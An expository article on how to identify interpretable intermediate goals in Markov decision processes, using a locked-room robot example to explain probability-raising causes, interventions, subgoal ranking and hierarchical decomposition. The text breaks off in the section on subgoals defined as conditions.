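# Interpretable intermediate goals in Markov decision processes, and how they compare with hierarchical reinforcement learning

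## Markov decision processes and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. At each step, an agent in some state picks an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Engineers use MDPs to plan robot movements and check communication protocols. MDPs also underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its choices through trial and reward. Solving an MDP means finding a good policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state.

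Policies tend to be long and hard to read. One way to explain a policy is to name an intermediate goal, which is a state, or a set of states that meet some condition, that the agent reaches on the way to its final goal. For example, an explanation might be "It is getting the key first."

### The locked room

A robot has one attempt to fetch a box from a locked room. It can take a steel key, take a brass key or climb through the window. It gets hold of the steel key with probability 0.9, and that key then opens the door with probability 0.8. The brass key is easier to get hold of (0.95) but less likely to open the door (0.6). The climb succeeds with probability 0.5. Any failure ends the attempt.

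As an MDP this has five states: the start, holding the steel key, holding the brass key, having the box, and having failed.

| State | Action | Next state if the action works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the steel key | Holding the steel key | 0.9 |
| Start | Take the brass key | Holding the brass key | 0.95 |
| Start | Climb through the window | Having the box | 0.5 |
| Holding the steel key | Open the door | Having the box | 0.8 |
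| Holding the brass key | Open the door | Having the box | 0.6 |

In every row the rest of the probability goes to the failed state.

*Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines a finite MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a function $P(s, a, t)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1 if the action is available in that state and to 0 otherwise. A state with no available actions is terminal. The robot's two terminal states are having the box and having failed.

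The word "only" in the definition above expresses the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier changes the odds of what comes next. Whether a model has this property depends on what the modeller puts into a state. Suppose the states recorded only where the robot stands. The property would fail, because the robot's chance of getting through the door would be 0.8 or 0.6 depending on which key it had picked up earlier. Adding the key to the state restores the property. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of repair always works in principle, because a modeller can put the entire past into the state, though the number of states may then become very large.

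A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The robot faces a real choice only at the start, since a robot with a key in hand has nothing left to do but try the door. So there are exactly three deterministic policies. (The literature has several words for the same thing: Baier and colleagues call a policy a scheduler, and control engineers call it a controller.)

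### Value and the chance of success

To compare policies one needs a score. In reinforcement learning the score comes from rewards, numbers that the agent receives as it acts. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favors reaching rewards sooner. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent counts only the next reward. Murphy also interprets $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

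The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. For the best policy, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_t P(s,a,t)\, V(t) \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the possible next states. We can solve this equation directly if we know all the probabilities and there are few enough states to list. Otherwise, a learning algorithm has to estimate the values or the policy from experience.

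The setup is simpler when an agent either reaches its goal or does not. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else, the run ends at the goal, and $\gamma = 1$. A run's return is then 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) define value this way in *dtControl2+ε*, a paper on a tool for writing policies compactly. A state's continuation value is then the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from that state.

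The robot's values come out by working backwards. Having the box is worth 1 and having failed is worth 0. Holding the steel key is therefore worth 0.8, and holding the brass key 0.6. At the start the three options give:

- steel key: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- brass key: 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57
- window: 0.5

The best policy takes the steel key. Out of 100 robots that follow it, on average 10 fail to get the key, 18 fail at the door and 72 return with the box. If a robot chose between options at random, its chance of success would be a weighted average of the options' chances, so randomizing cannot beat 0.72. A robot that looked only one step ahead would choose the brass key, which it is more likely to pick up, and its chance of returning with the box would be 15 percentage points lower. The best choice maximizes the chance of reaching the intermediate state multiplied by the continuation value there.

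Discounting can change which route is best. The key routes take two actions and the window takes one, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ the steel key is worth $0.72\gamma$, while the window is still worth 0.5 because its reward comes on the first action. The window is better when $\gamma$ is below about 0.69. From here on, the robot example assumes no discounting.

Without a discount, choosing an action with the highest value in each state is not always enough in larger problems, because the actions also have to make progress toward the goal. Kinská and colleagues describe an MDP with two states in which the agent can reach the goal with certainty from either state. Every action there has the maximal value of 1, including those that only move the agent to the other state. A policy that always picks those actions goes back and forth forever and never reaches the goal. The locked room has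 no loops, so this problem does not arise there.

### Why a policy is hard to read

The robot's policy fits in a table with three rows. Policies for realistic systems can have millions of rows, and Kinská and colleagues write that such tables are too large and unstructured for even domain experts to understand.

Their own results suggest that much of a large decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions about the state, ending in actions) is unnecessary. In one example, a robot on a hillside grid must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it slides south one time in ten. A tree needs 33 nodes to reproduce the best policy exactly. Dropping details that cannot affect the result, such as choices in places the robot never visits, reduces it to 21 nodes. If the chance of success may fall by up to 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the border,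 and then down. In another example, a protocol by which five processes share a resource, the older version of the tool produced a tree of 171,373 nodes and the new one produced a single node. The choices in the larger tree made no difference, because success was certain from every reachable state whichever process the scheduler picked.

A table has one row for each choice, whether or not the choice affects the chance of success. To identify the choices that matter, Kinská and colleagues use agency, the difference between the highest and lowest chances of success that any policy can achieve from a state. At the start, the robot's agency is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. Once it holds a key, its agency is zero because only one action remains. Removing the rows where the choice doesn't matter helps, but the short tree is still a list of actions ("up, right, down"), and the reader has to work out what the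 route is for.

Neural networks make policies harder to interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and attributes much of the need for such explanations to the opacity of deep networks. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a policy network as a function that takes in numbers describing the state, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. It repeats this layer by layer and ends with one number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) includes a small network of a similar kind, which was trained to play an Atari game from the 128 bytes of the console's memory and consists of 13,586 unlabelled numbers.

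Machines, at least, can sometimes read such numbers. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), an AI model looked at the weights of small game-playing networks and predicted what each network would do after each of fifteen histories of the opponent's moves. It got all fifteen actions right in 34 of 36 replies and named the strategy correctly in 30 of 36. The networks were tiny, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Even an exact list of actions only shows what a network does after each history, without explaining why.

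Reading a policy from end to end may not reveal its aim, because two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. This is one of the starting points of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which studies the problem of inferring a reward function from a policy. In the locked room, if one robot is rewarded for the box alone and another for the box plus a small bonus for holding the steel key, both take the steel key and try the door. An observer who watched them only in this room could not work out which robot had which reward.

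Something similar has happened with trained agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze in which an agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. The training levels could hardly have exposed this, because an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests in most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the order of training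 also matters, because earlier stages can shape what an agent pursues in new situations.

### What naming the steel key adds

"It goes for the steel key" identifies the best of the robot's three policies, but it isn't much shorter than a table of three rows. If the corridor is a grid of 100 cells and the robot moves one cell at a time, the table needs a row for every cell with no key, with the steel key and with the brass key. That makes 300 rows, each giving a direction. "It goes for the steel key, then the door" still describes the policy, and a reader with a floor plan can use it to rebuild most of the rows that matter.

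The sentence can be short because the reader does part of the planning. It leaves out the steel key's 0.72 chance of success, its margin over the brass key, and any detour around a wet patch on the floor. But if somebody moves a cabinet into the corridor, the sentence stays true while many rows of the table become wrong. The sentence also stays true after some changes in the odds, because the steel key remains the best choice as long as its two probabilities multiply to more than 0.57. With a 0.9 chance of picking up the key, the chance of opening the lock could fall from 0.8 to about 0.64 before the explanation needed changing.

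In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make the same point about explanations by purpose in general. For example, a driver who means to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed. The researchers asked 54 people to explain what a car did in short animations and 382 others to rate the explanations. The best predictor of an explanation's perceived quality was how much it seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. But ratings measure what people like, and people can like an explanation that is wrong.

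Intermediate goals may also help by reducing the computation that planning takes. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people break up tasks to plan with less computation without doing much worse at the task. Breadth-first search, for example, examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. On an open grid the number of cells within $d$ steps grows roughly with $d^2$, so two searches of half the length examine about half as many cells as one long search. Correa and colleagues found such a reduction in a small grid task with a subgoal at the midpoint of the path. The subgoal lengthened the search for a planner that moved at random, because it would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. In an experiment with 806 people on 30 different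 networks of places, their account fitted people's choices of subgoal better than the rival theories of what subgoals are for.

This does not settle whether the steel key is a cause of the robot's success or only a step on the way. Suppose the robot must cross a doormat to get anywhere, and always crosses it safely. Every successful run then includes the doormat, but under the best policy the chance of success is 0.72 both before and after the mat. Having the steel key raises that chance to 0.8. Baier and colleagues base a definition of cause on such increases. But the robot could also have succeeded without the steel key, by using the brass key or the window, so we still need to say exactly what the test should be.

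Most plans also have more than one intermediate goal. If the steel key were in a drawer with its own lock, and the box were too heavy to lift without a trolley, a planner would have to know which goals depend on which, what order to pursue them in, and whether multiplying the probabilities along the chain still gives the right answer.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has long split tasks into subgoals. A higher level chooses subgoals or extended actions, and a lower level carries them out. In the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Luo lists interpretability among the hoped-for benefits but cautions that more abstract representations are only "sometimes" easier for people to understand. Saulières notes that the field's original purpose was to improve performance, not to provide explanations. The remaining question is what a causal intermediate state offers that these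 subgoals do not.

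## When an intermediate state counts as a cause of success

The loosest test counts an intermediate state as a cause of success if a successful robot passed through it. Suppose the corridor has a wet patch where robots fall half the time. If a robot crosses the patch without falling and returns with the box, the patch counts as a cause of its success under this test, even though crossing it only lowered the robot's chances.

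A tighter test is whether the state was unavoidable. A bottleneck state is a state that every successful path from start to goal passes through. The doormat is a bottleneck and the steel key is not, so this test accepts the doormat, which makes no difference to the robot's chances, and rejects the key, which does. (Some hierarchical reinforcement learning methods search for bottlenecks anyway, because they make convenient subgoals.)

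A bottleneck can still be a cause of success, but only if the robot might have failed to reach it. If every success passes through a state $c$, then under any policy the chance of success is the chance of reaching $c$ multiplied by the chance of success from there. Without the window and the brass key, the steel key becomes a bottleneck, and getting it raises the robot's chance of success from 0.72 to 0.8. The robot reaches the doormat with probability 1, so crossing it doesn't change the chance of success.

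### The probability-raising definitions

On a counterfactual view that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, the effect would not have happened without the cause. Baier and colleagues start from a weaker version for systems that involve chance, in which the effect would have been less likely without the cause, and they add that a cause must come before its effect. In an MDP, the probability of success depends on the policy, so "less likely" is undefined until a policy is chosen. They therefore require the cause to raise the probability of the effect under every policy.

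Let $G$ be the set of goal states, which are all terminal and do not include the start. Let $C$ be a nonempty set of other states, and suppose the agent can get from the start to each state in $C$ without first passing through another state in $C$. Write $P^\pi(G)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches the goal, and $P^\pi(G \mid C)$ for the same probability among runs that visit $C$.

The set $C$ is a global probability-raising cause if, for every policy $\pi$ that has some chance of reaching $C$,

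$$P^\pi(G \mid C) > P^\pi(G).$$

It is a strict probability-raising cause if, for each state $c$ in $C$ and every policy $\pi$ that has some chance of reaching $c$ before any other state in $C$,

$$P^\pi(G \mid c \text{ comes first}) > P^\pi(G).$$

The global definition treats the set of states, such as all those where the agent has a key, as a unit. It suits a monitor that cannot distinguish between states in the set. The strict definition must hold for each state separately, which suits someone who wants a list of states to aim for or avoid.

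The setup ensures temporal priority: the cause cannot come after the goal, because no goal state belongs to $C$ and a run ends when it reaches the goal. The start state cannot belong to a cause, because every run visits it and the two sides of the inequality would be equal.

Every strict cause is also a global cause, since the chance of success after reaching $C$ is a weighted average of the chances after reaching its members. The two definitions coincide for a single state, but a larger set can be a global cause even if one of its members lowers the chance of success. Baier and colleagues give an example without any choices, in which a run visits each of two states with probability 1/3. Success is certain from one state and has probability 1/4 from the other, and the overall chance is 1/2. The chance of success after reaching the pair is 5/8, so the pair is a global cause, but not a strict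 one because reaching the weaker state lowers the chance of success.

### Testing the keys

There are infinitely many policies, because a policy can choose actions at random and depend on the past, but we only need to check the worst case. The policy most likely to refute the claim that $c$ is a cause makes success as likely as possible until it reaches $c$, and as unlikely as possible from then on.

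The algorithm that Baier and colleagues use computes two probabilities. The first, $w$, is the lowest probability of success from state $c$ under any policy. The second, $q$, is the highest probability of success from the start in a modified model where reaching $c$ always leads to success with probability $w$. The state $c$ is a strict cause if $w > q$ and is not if $w < q$.

A robot holding the steel key can only try the door, so $w = 0.8$. Its best chance of success from the start is $q = 0.72$. Since $w > q$, the steel-key state is a strict cause.

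For the brass key, $w = 0.6$ and $q$ is again 0.72, so the brass-key state is not a cause. This looks odd at first. A robot that always goes for the brass key succeeds with probability 0.57, and 0.6 is an improvement. A robot that always goes for the steel key never holds the brass one, so the definition ignores it. The trouble comes from mixed policies. A robot that chooses steel nine times in ten and brass otherwise succeeds with probability

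$$0.9 \times 0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.57 = 0.705.$$

In runs where the robot ends up with the brass key, it succeeds with probability only 0.6. Having the brass key is a sign that success is less likely, because it means the coin flip selected the worse plan. If the robot chooses only between the keys, choosing the steel key in at least 20% but less than 100% of runs refutes the claim.

The result of the test can also depend on whether the policy has memory. Baier and colleagues describe an MDP in which the agent may return to the same choice after passing through the candidate state. The candidate passes the test under every policy without memory, but fails it under a policy that takes one action on the first visit and another on the second. That policy succeeds with probability 5/16 overall and only 1/4 after the candidate.

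The two key states together are a global cause. Any mixture of the robot's plans for getting a key succeeds with a probability $s$ between 0.57 and 0.72. Adding window-climbing to the mixture can only lower the overall chance, because the window gives 0.5. Once the robot has a key, its chance is higher than $s$ because it no longer risks failing to pick one up. The set therefore passes the test under every policy. It is not a strict cause, because the brass key state fails the test on its own.

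If the window worked with probability exactly 0.8, $w$ and $q$ would be equal, and we would also have to check whether a policy that achieves $q$ can ever reach the steel key. It can't, because any policy that sometimes takes the key instead of climbing through the window would fall short of $q$. The steel-key state would therefore still be a strict cause.

### When no state qualifies

If climbing through the window worked with probability 0.85, the steel key would stop being a cause, even though the key and the lock were unchanged. A robot that almost always climbed and rarely went for the key would succeed nearly 85% of the time, but its chance of success once it had the key would be only 80%.

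Adding an action, "throw the key away", that ends in failure would be just as damaging. The lowest chance of success from either key state would then be 0, so the key states would not be causes, either separately or together. The best policy would never throw the key away, but the definition covers every policy. In any model where the agent can always ruin its chances of success, no state before the goal qualifies as a cause. Many realistic models are like this, and it is the definition's main weakness for explaining what a competent agent does.

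Baier and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is "fairly strong" and that often no cause exists. They suggest narrowing the class of policies with a rule about which action sequences to allow. An engineer might exclude policies that throw keys away, or use a log of what the robot did. If the log shows that this robot always goes for the brass key, the comparison is 0.6 against 0.57, and the brass key counts as a cause after all. Anyone who calls a state a cause should therefore specify which policies the claim covers.

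Sometimes no intermediate state counts as a cause of success. If the chance of success is the same from every state before the end of the run, knowing which of these states the agent visited doesn't help predict whether it will succeed.

If a set of states is a global cause, then the state in it with the highest worst-case chance of success is a cause by itself. In the locked room, that state is the steel key. Testing the states one at a time is therefore enough to determine whether any cause exists.

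### How many of the successes a cause accounts for

A state can raise the chance of success even if most successful runs never visit it. To measure this, Baier and colleagues treat a visit to the state as a prediction that the run will succeed, then score that prediction using standard statistical measures for yes-or-no predictions.

Take 100 robots that choose between the steel key and the window by tossing a fair coin. On average they end up as follows.

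| | Returns with the box | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held the steel key | 36 | 9 |
| Never held it | 25 | 30 |

- Precision is the share of robots with the key that succeed: 36/45 = 0.8.
- Recall is the share of successful robots that had the key: 36/61, or about 0.59.
- The coverage ratio divides the successes with the key by the successes without it: 36/25 = 1.44.
- The f-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 72/106, or about 0.68.

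These scores are for one policy. Baier and colleagues score the cause itself by taking the lowest value of each measure under any policy. Precision stays at 0.8, but recall, coverage ratio and f-score all fall to 0 because a robot that always uses the window succeeds half the time without ever touching the key. Baier and colleagues prove that recall and f-score are 0 exactly when some policy has a chance of success but no chance of visiting the cause.

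Worst-case recall therefore shows whether an agent can succeed without passing through the cause. It is 1 for a bottleneck, because every successful run passes through that state. The scores under a particular robot's own policy describe that robot better, since a worst-case recall of 0 doesn't show whether it always uses the window or never does.

Different causes can also score best on different measures. One strict cause with the best possible recall consists of all the states that pass the test on their own and that the agent can reach without first visiting another such state. These states are the earliest causes, and they can be less precise than later ones. In an example from Baier and colleagues, an early state has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, while a later state has the same recall and a precision of 1, so the later state has the higher f-score. But a state just before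 the goal can have an excellent score and explain very little, and the earlier state may be more useful to someone who wants an explanation in advance.

### The cost of finding causes

For strict causes the checks are fast. The time they take grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the MDP, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Global causes are harder. The global condition is equivalent to

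$$P^\pi(C) \cdot P^\pi(G \text{ without } C) < \big(1 - P^\pi(C)\big) \cdot P^\pi(C \text{ and then } G).$$

For the coin-tossing robots this reads 0.45 × 0.25 < 0.55 × 0.36, which is true. The policy affects both factors in each product, so looking for a policy that breaks the condition means solving a system with a quadratic inequality. The results of Baier and colleagues for MDPs are:

| Task | Strict causes | Global causes |
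|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is a cause | Polynomial time | In coNP |
| Compute the recall, coverage ratio and f-score of a given cause | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Find the cause with the best recall or coverage ratio | Polynomial time | Polynomial space |
| Find the cause with the best f-score | Polynomial space | Polynomial space |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a policy under which the set fails to raise the probability. Polynomial space means that memory use stays manageable, though the running time may not, because a computer can try the candidate sets one after another and reuse the same memory. For global causes, even deciding whether some cause beats a given score is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. This is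 a reason to prefer strict causes when explaining a large system.

### A lamp that predicts success

Suppose a lamp in the corridor lights up whenever a robot takes the steel key. In the MDP, "the lamp is on" and "the robot holds the steel key" describe the same state. The lamp therefore counts as a cause of success whenever the key does, with the same precision and recall. No calculation on this MDP can distinguish them, even though switching on the lamp would not help the robot.

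The lamp would work well for an alarm system. *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) defines a related kind of cause, designed with alarms in mind, for systems without choices. The designer picks a probability threshold $p$, for instance for the risk that a drone will crash. A $p$-cause is a set of partial runs after which the effect has a probability of at least $p$, and almost every run that reaches the effect must begin with one of them. Such causes always exist, but some are trivial. For a robot that always goes for the steel key, taking the key is a $p$-cause of success at a threshold of 0.75. At 0.9, the only partial run that qualifies is the one in which the robot already has the box.

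Finding out whether the key or the lamp causes success requires an intervention, which means setting something by hand. If somebody switches on the lamp at the start, the best policy still succeeds with probability 0.72. If somebody removes the bulb and the robot takes the key in the dark, its chance of success is still 0.8. In the original model, the lamp is on exactly when the robot has the key, so the modeller has to add new states for these situations and know what happens in them.

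Interventions on a complete state are simpler because the state contains everything that matters for the future. A robot that is handed the steel key has a 0.8 chance of success, the same as a robot that picked up the key itself. When a condition covers only part of the state, observing that it holds and making it hold give different chances of success. "The lamp is on" is such a condition once the model includes lamps that somebody switched on by hand.

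Baier and colleagues also test whether an action is a cause by making two copies of the MDP. In the first, the agent must take the action in a certain state, and in the second it cannot take it there. A fair coin decides which copy the agent enters, as in a randomized trial. The action passes if entering the first copy raises the chance of success under every policy. Going for the steel key passes, because it gives a 0.72 chance of success and the alternatives give at most 0.57. Going for the brass key fails the test. The method does not work if the agent can return to the state where it makes the choice.

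### Ranking subgoals by their causal effect

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) uses interventions to choose which states on a robot's best path are worth mentioning. The method needs a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each state on the path, the simulated agent takes several random actions and then follows its policy again. The state's importance is the share of trials in which the agent returns to it before reaching the goal, so a high score means the agent has no easy way around that state.

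They interpret this number as an approximate average causal effect, the difference that an intervention makes to the average outcome:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{allow} = 1)) - P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{allow} = 0)).$$

The operator $do$ marks a value that somebody sets by hand. When "allow" is 1, the agent may take its best action in that state, and when it is 0, the agent may not. Sakai and colleagues take the first probability to be 1, so the effect is the chance that the agent fails without that action.

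The method was tested in a small grid where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Importance was high around step 7, when the agent took the key, and at steps 14 to 16, when it went through the door. A state became a subgoal if its importance was above the path's average and the next state's importance was below it. The resulting subgoals were "get key", "pass through door" and "reach goal".

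As a check, they gave an untrained agent bonus rewards for reaching the key and door subgoals. It learned the best route in significantly fewer attempts than agents with bonuses at two randomly chosen states, as long as neither random state matched a subgoal. Adding more subgoals did not significantly speed up learning. This is evidence that the two subgoals help an agent learn in one small maze, but it does not show that they cause success.

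The measure is closer to a graded bottleneck test than to probability-raising. A robot that is not allowed to step off the doormat never reaches the box, so the formula gives the doormat the highest possible score, even though reaching the doormat does not change the robot's chances. The formula measures the effect of acting well in a state, whereas the definitions of Baier and colleagues concern the effect of having reached it.

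The estimate also depends on loops. Sakai and colleagues note that it breaks down where agents seldom return to a state, as on a highway, where a driver who misses an interchange does not come back to it. The locked room has no loops, so every state would get an importance of 0. For such cases, they suggest comparing the expected reward with and without the best action. The difference is 0.72 − 0.57 = 0.15 at the start. It is largest once the robot has the steel key, at 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, because the robot then has no other action to try.

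### Causes of the choice

Asking why the robot got the box is different from asking why it went for the steel key. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second kind of question, why an agent chose an action. It uses a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from other variables and, where needed, random noise. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a chosen value and recomputes whatever depends on it. The model represents the computation that turns an MDP into a best policy, so an explanation can refer to features of the state, rewards or other parts of the MDP. The method looks for the variables whose current values led to the action.

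In the locked room, the robot would switch to the brass key if the steel key's chance of opening the door fell from 0.8 to 0.6, but it would not change its choice if the window's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.7. For changes this small, the steel key's chance is part of the reason for the choice, unlike the window's. Larger problems have too many combinations of changes to try them all, so MeanRESP, the algorithm of Nashed and colleagues, has approximate versions.

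An explanation of this kind is about the agent's own model. Even if the robot is wrong and the steel key never fits the lock, the explanation is correct, because the 0.8 in the robot's model causes it to go for the key.

### What caused this particular success

The probability-raising tests concern what tends to happen. One can also ask about a single run, such as whether taking the steel key caused a particular robot to succeed in getting the box. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation.

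Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, adapt a definition by Luke Fenton-Glynn. It has two conditions. First, the cause and then the effect must have some chance of occurring in the actual world. Second, the effect must be less likely in every counterfactual world that lacks the cause but agrees with the actual world on a chosen set of other facts. They criticize many earlier probabilistic accounts for leaving out counterfactuals or for failing to hold such facts fixed.

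Holding facts fixed rules out the lamp as a cause of success, provided the modeller includes the key among those facts. If the robot has the key in both worlds and the lamp is on in only one, the chance of success is 0.8 in both. If no facts are held fixed, the robot also lacks the key in the world where the lamp is off, so the lamp counts as a cause.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues work with systems that have no loops and no remaining choices, such as an MDP with a fixed policy. In their main example, a car has to climb out of a valley, and random disturbances put it in one of two states with equal probability after the first step. Runs through one of these states fail with a total probability of 0.345, compared with 0.15 for runs that avoid it. They conclude that this state is the cause of the failure.

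Both figures include how often each branch occurs, which can distort the comparison when the branches are not equally common. If a robot goes for the steel key one time in four and otherwise climbs through the window, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 for success with the key and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for success without it. The key would fail the test only because the robot seldom uses it. The conditional comparison of Baier and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes only the robots that have the key.

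For larger systems, Rafieioskouei and colleagues merge similar states before searching for a cause and split them again if the search fails. Merging gives a range for each probability instead of an exact value, so they accept a cause in the merged model only if the lowest probability of the effect with the cause exceeds the highest probability without it. They report efficiency gains of up to 95% and apply the method to a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot.

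### Why an MDP only limits the counterfactuals

Suppose a robot has taken the steel key. The MDP doesn't determine whether the robot would have succeeded if it had tried the window instead. It gives success probabilities of 0.9 for picking up the steel key and 0.5 for the window, but it doesn't specify how the two outcomes are related. A strong gripper might help with both, or damp air might make the key slippery and the window frame easier to open.

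Two possible worlds each contain 100 attempts. For every attempt, it is fixed whether the robot would pick up the steel key if it tried, and whether it would get through the window if it tried.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Both would work | 40 | 50 |
| Only the key would work | 50 | 40 |
| Only the window would work | 10 | 0 |
| Neither would work | 0 | 10 |

The key works 90 times and the window 50 times in both worlds, so both fit the same MDP. But among the robots that picked up the key, the window would have worked for 40 out of 90 in World A and 50 out of 90 in World B. These are the extremes, so we can conclude only that the answer lies between 0.44 and 0.56.

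Among the robots that failed to pick up the key, the fraction that would have got through the window could be anything from 0 to 1, and the MDP does not narrow this range. The fraction is 1 in World A and 0 in World B.

More data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because each attempt uses either the key or the window, so no experiment shows both outcomes for the same attempt. A modeller can get a single number only by assuming something about the mechanism. Assuming that the two outcomes are independent, for example, gives 0.5 in both cases. The comparison of 0.8 with 0.72 needs no such assumption, because it concerns averages over many runs, which the MDP determines.

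## Splitting a problem at one intermediate state

The steel-key plan in the locked room succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The same multiplication lets a planner solve a problem in two parts, one ending at the intermediate state and the other starting there. The multiplication is exact for a single state, but it can lead a controller to the wrong choice when several states satisfy the intermediate condition, such as "have a key".

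### The product rule

Let $z$ be one state of an MDP and $V(z)$ its continuation value, here the best chance of reaching the goal $G$ from $z$. Then

$$\max_\pi P^\pi(\text{reach } z \text{ and then } G) = \Big[\max_\pi P^\pi(\text{reach } z)\Big] \times V(z).$$

No policy can beat the right-hand side. Its chance of reaching $z$ is at most the first factor. Once it is in $z$, its chance of reaching the goal is at most $V(z)$, whatever happened on the way, because in an MDP the past has no effect on the odds. A policy that pursues $z$ as well as possible and then switches to the best policy from $z$ achieves both maxima, so the two sides are equal. (The policy may need to remember whether it has visited $z$. A guard robot that must check a storeroom before going home uses the same corridor in both directions.)

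The two factors are independent, so one engineer can work out how to get the steel key without knowing anything about the lock, while another works on the lock. Junges and Spaan (2022), in *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, use this kind of independence to analyse large models. If a model with $S$ states divides into $n$ equal parts, a planner can solve $n$ problems of $S/n$ states each and then one small problem with $n$ states. Junges and Spaan give two conditions, either of which guarantees that the separate solutions fit together without loss. The first is that each part leads to only one state outside itself, and the second is that the agent has no choices inside it. A task that can fail leads to two outside states, success and failure, but they note that it is then often easy to see that the best local policy is to aim for success. The robot's first task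 is like this, since failing is worth nothing.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward only at the goal, the time taken to reach $z$ matters as well. If $T$ is the number of steps before the agent first reaches $z$, the best value of going through $z$ is

$$\Big[\max_\pi E^\pi\big(\gamma^{T}\big)\Big] \times V(z),$$

where $\gamma^T$ counts as 0 if the agent never gets there and $V(z)$ is now the discounted value. Discounting can also change the best way to reach $z$. Suppose the robot could also approach the key carefully, taking three steps and succeeding with probability 0.95. Without discounting it should be careful. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.973, the quick grab is better. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, builds the same correction into a learning algorithm. When a subtask ends, the algorithm counts the $N$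 steps it took and multiplies the value of the resulting state by $\gamma^N$.

If there are penalties along the way, the two engineers can no longer work independently. Suppose the careful approach carries a penalty of 0.03 and raises the chance of getting the key by 0.05. It is worthwhile if the key is worth 0.8, because the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, but not if the key is worth 0.5, because the gain is then only 0.025. The first engineer therefore has to ask the second what the key is worth.

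### Successes that bypass the state

The product covers only the runs that go through $z$. For the overall chance of success we have to add the runs that reach the goal some other way:

$$V(\text{start}) = \max_\pi \Big[ P^\pi(\text{reach } z)\, V(z) + P^\pi(G \text{ without } z) \Big].$$

If $z$ is a bottleneck, the second term is 0 and only the product remains. Otherwise, the same policy determines both terms, and the policy that is best at reaching $z$ may be bad at succeeding without reaching it.

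Suppose a robot that fails to pick up the steel key can still try the window. Its chance of success rises to 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. A firmer grip would get the key with probability 0.92 but leave no second chance after a failure, so the robot would succeed with probability 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.736. A controller whose only goal is to reach the key would choose the firmer grip, even though it makes the robot less likely to complete the task. The loss from ignoring the second term can never exceed the highest chance of success without $z$, so naming $z$ is safest when there are few good ways to succeed without it.

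### When the subgoal is a condition

"Have a key" describes two states, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.6. The chance of success given that the robot has a key is therefore not one number. It depends on which key the robot is likely to have, and so on the policy that got it there. For a set $C$ of states, the best chance of success through $C$ is

$$\max_\pi \sum_{c \in C} P^\pi(c \text{ comes first})\, V(c).$$

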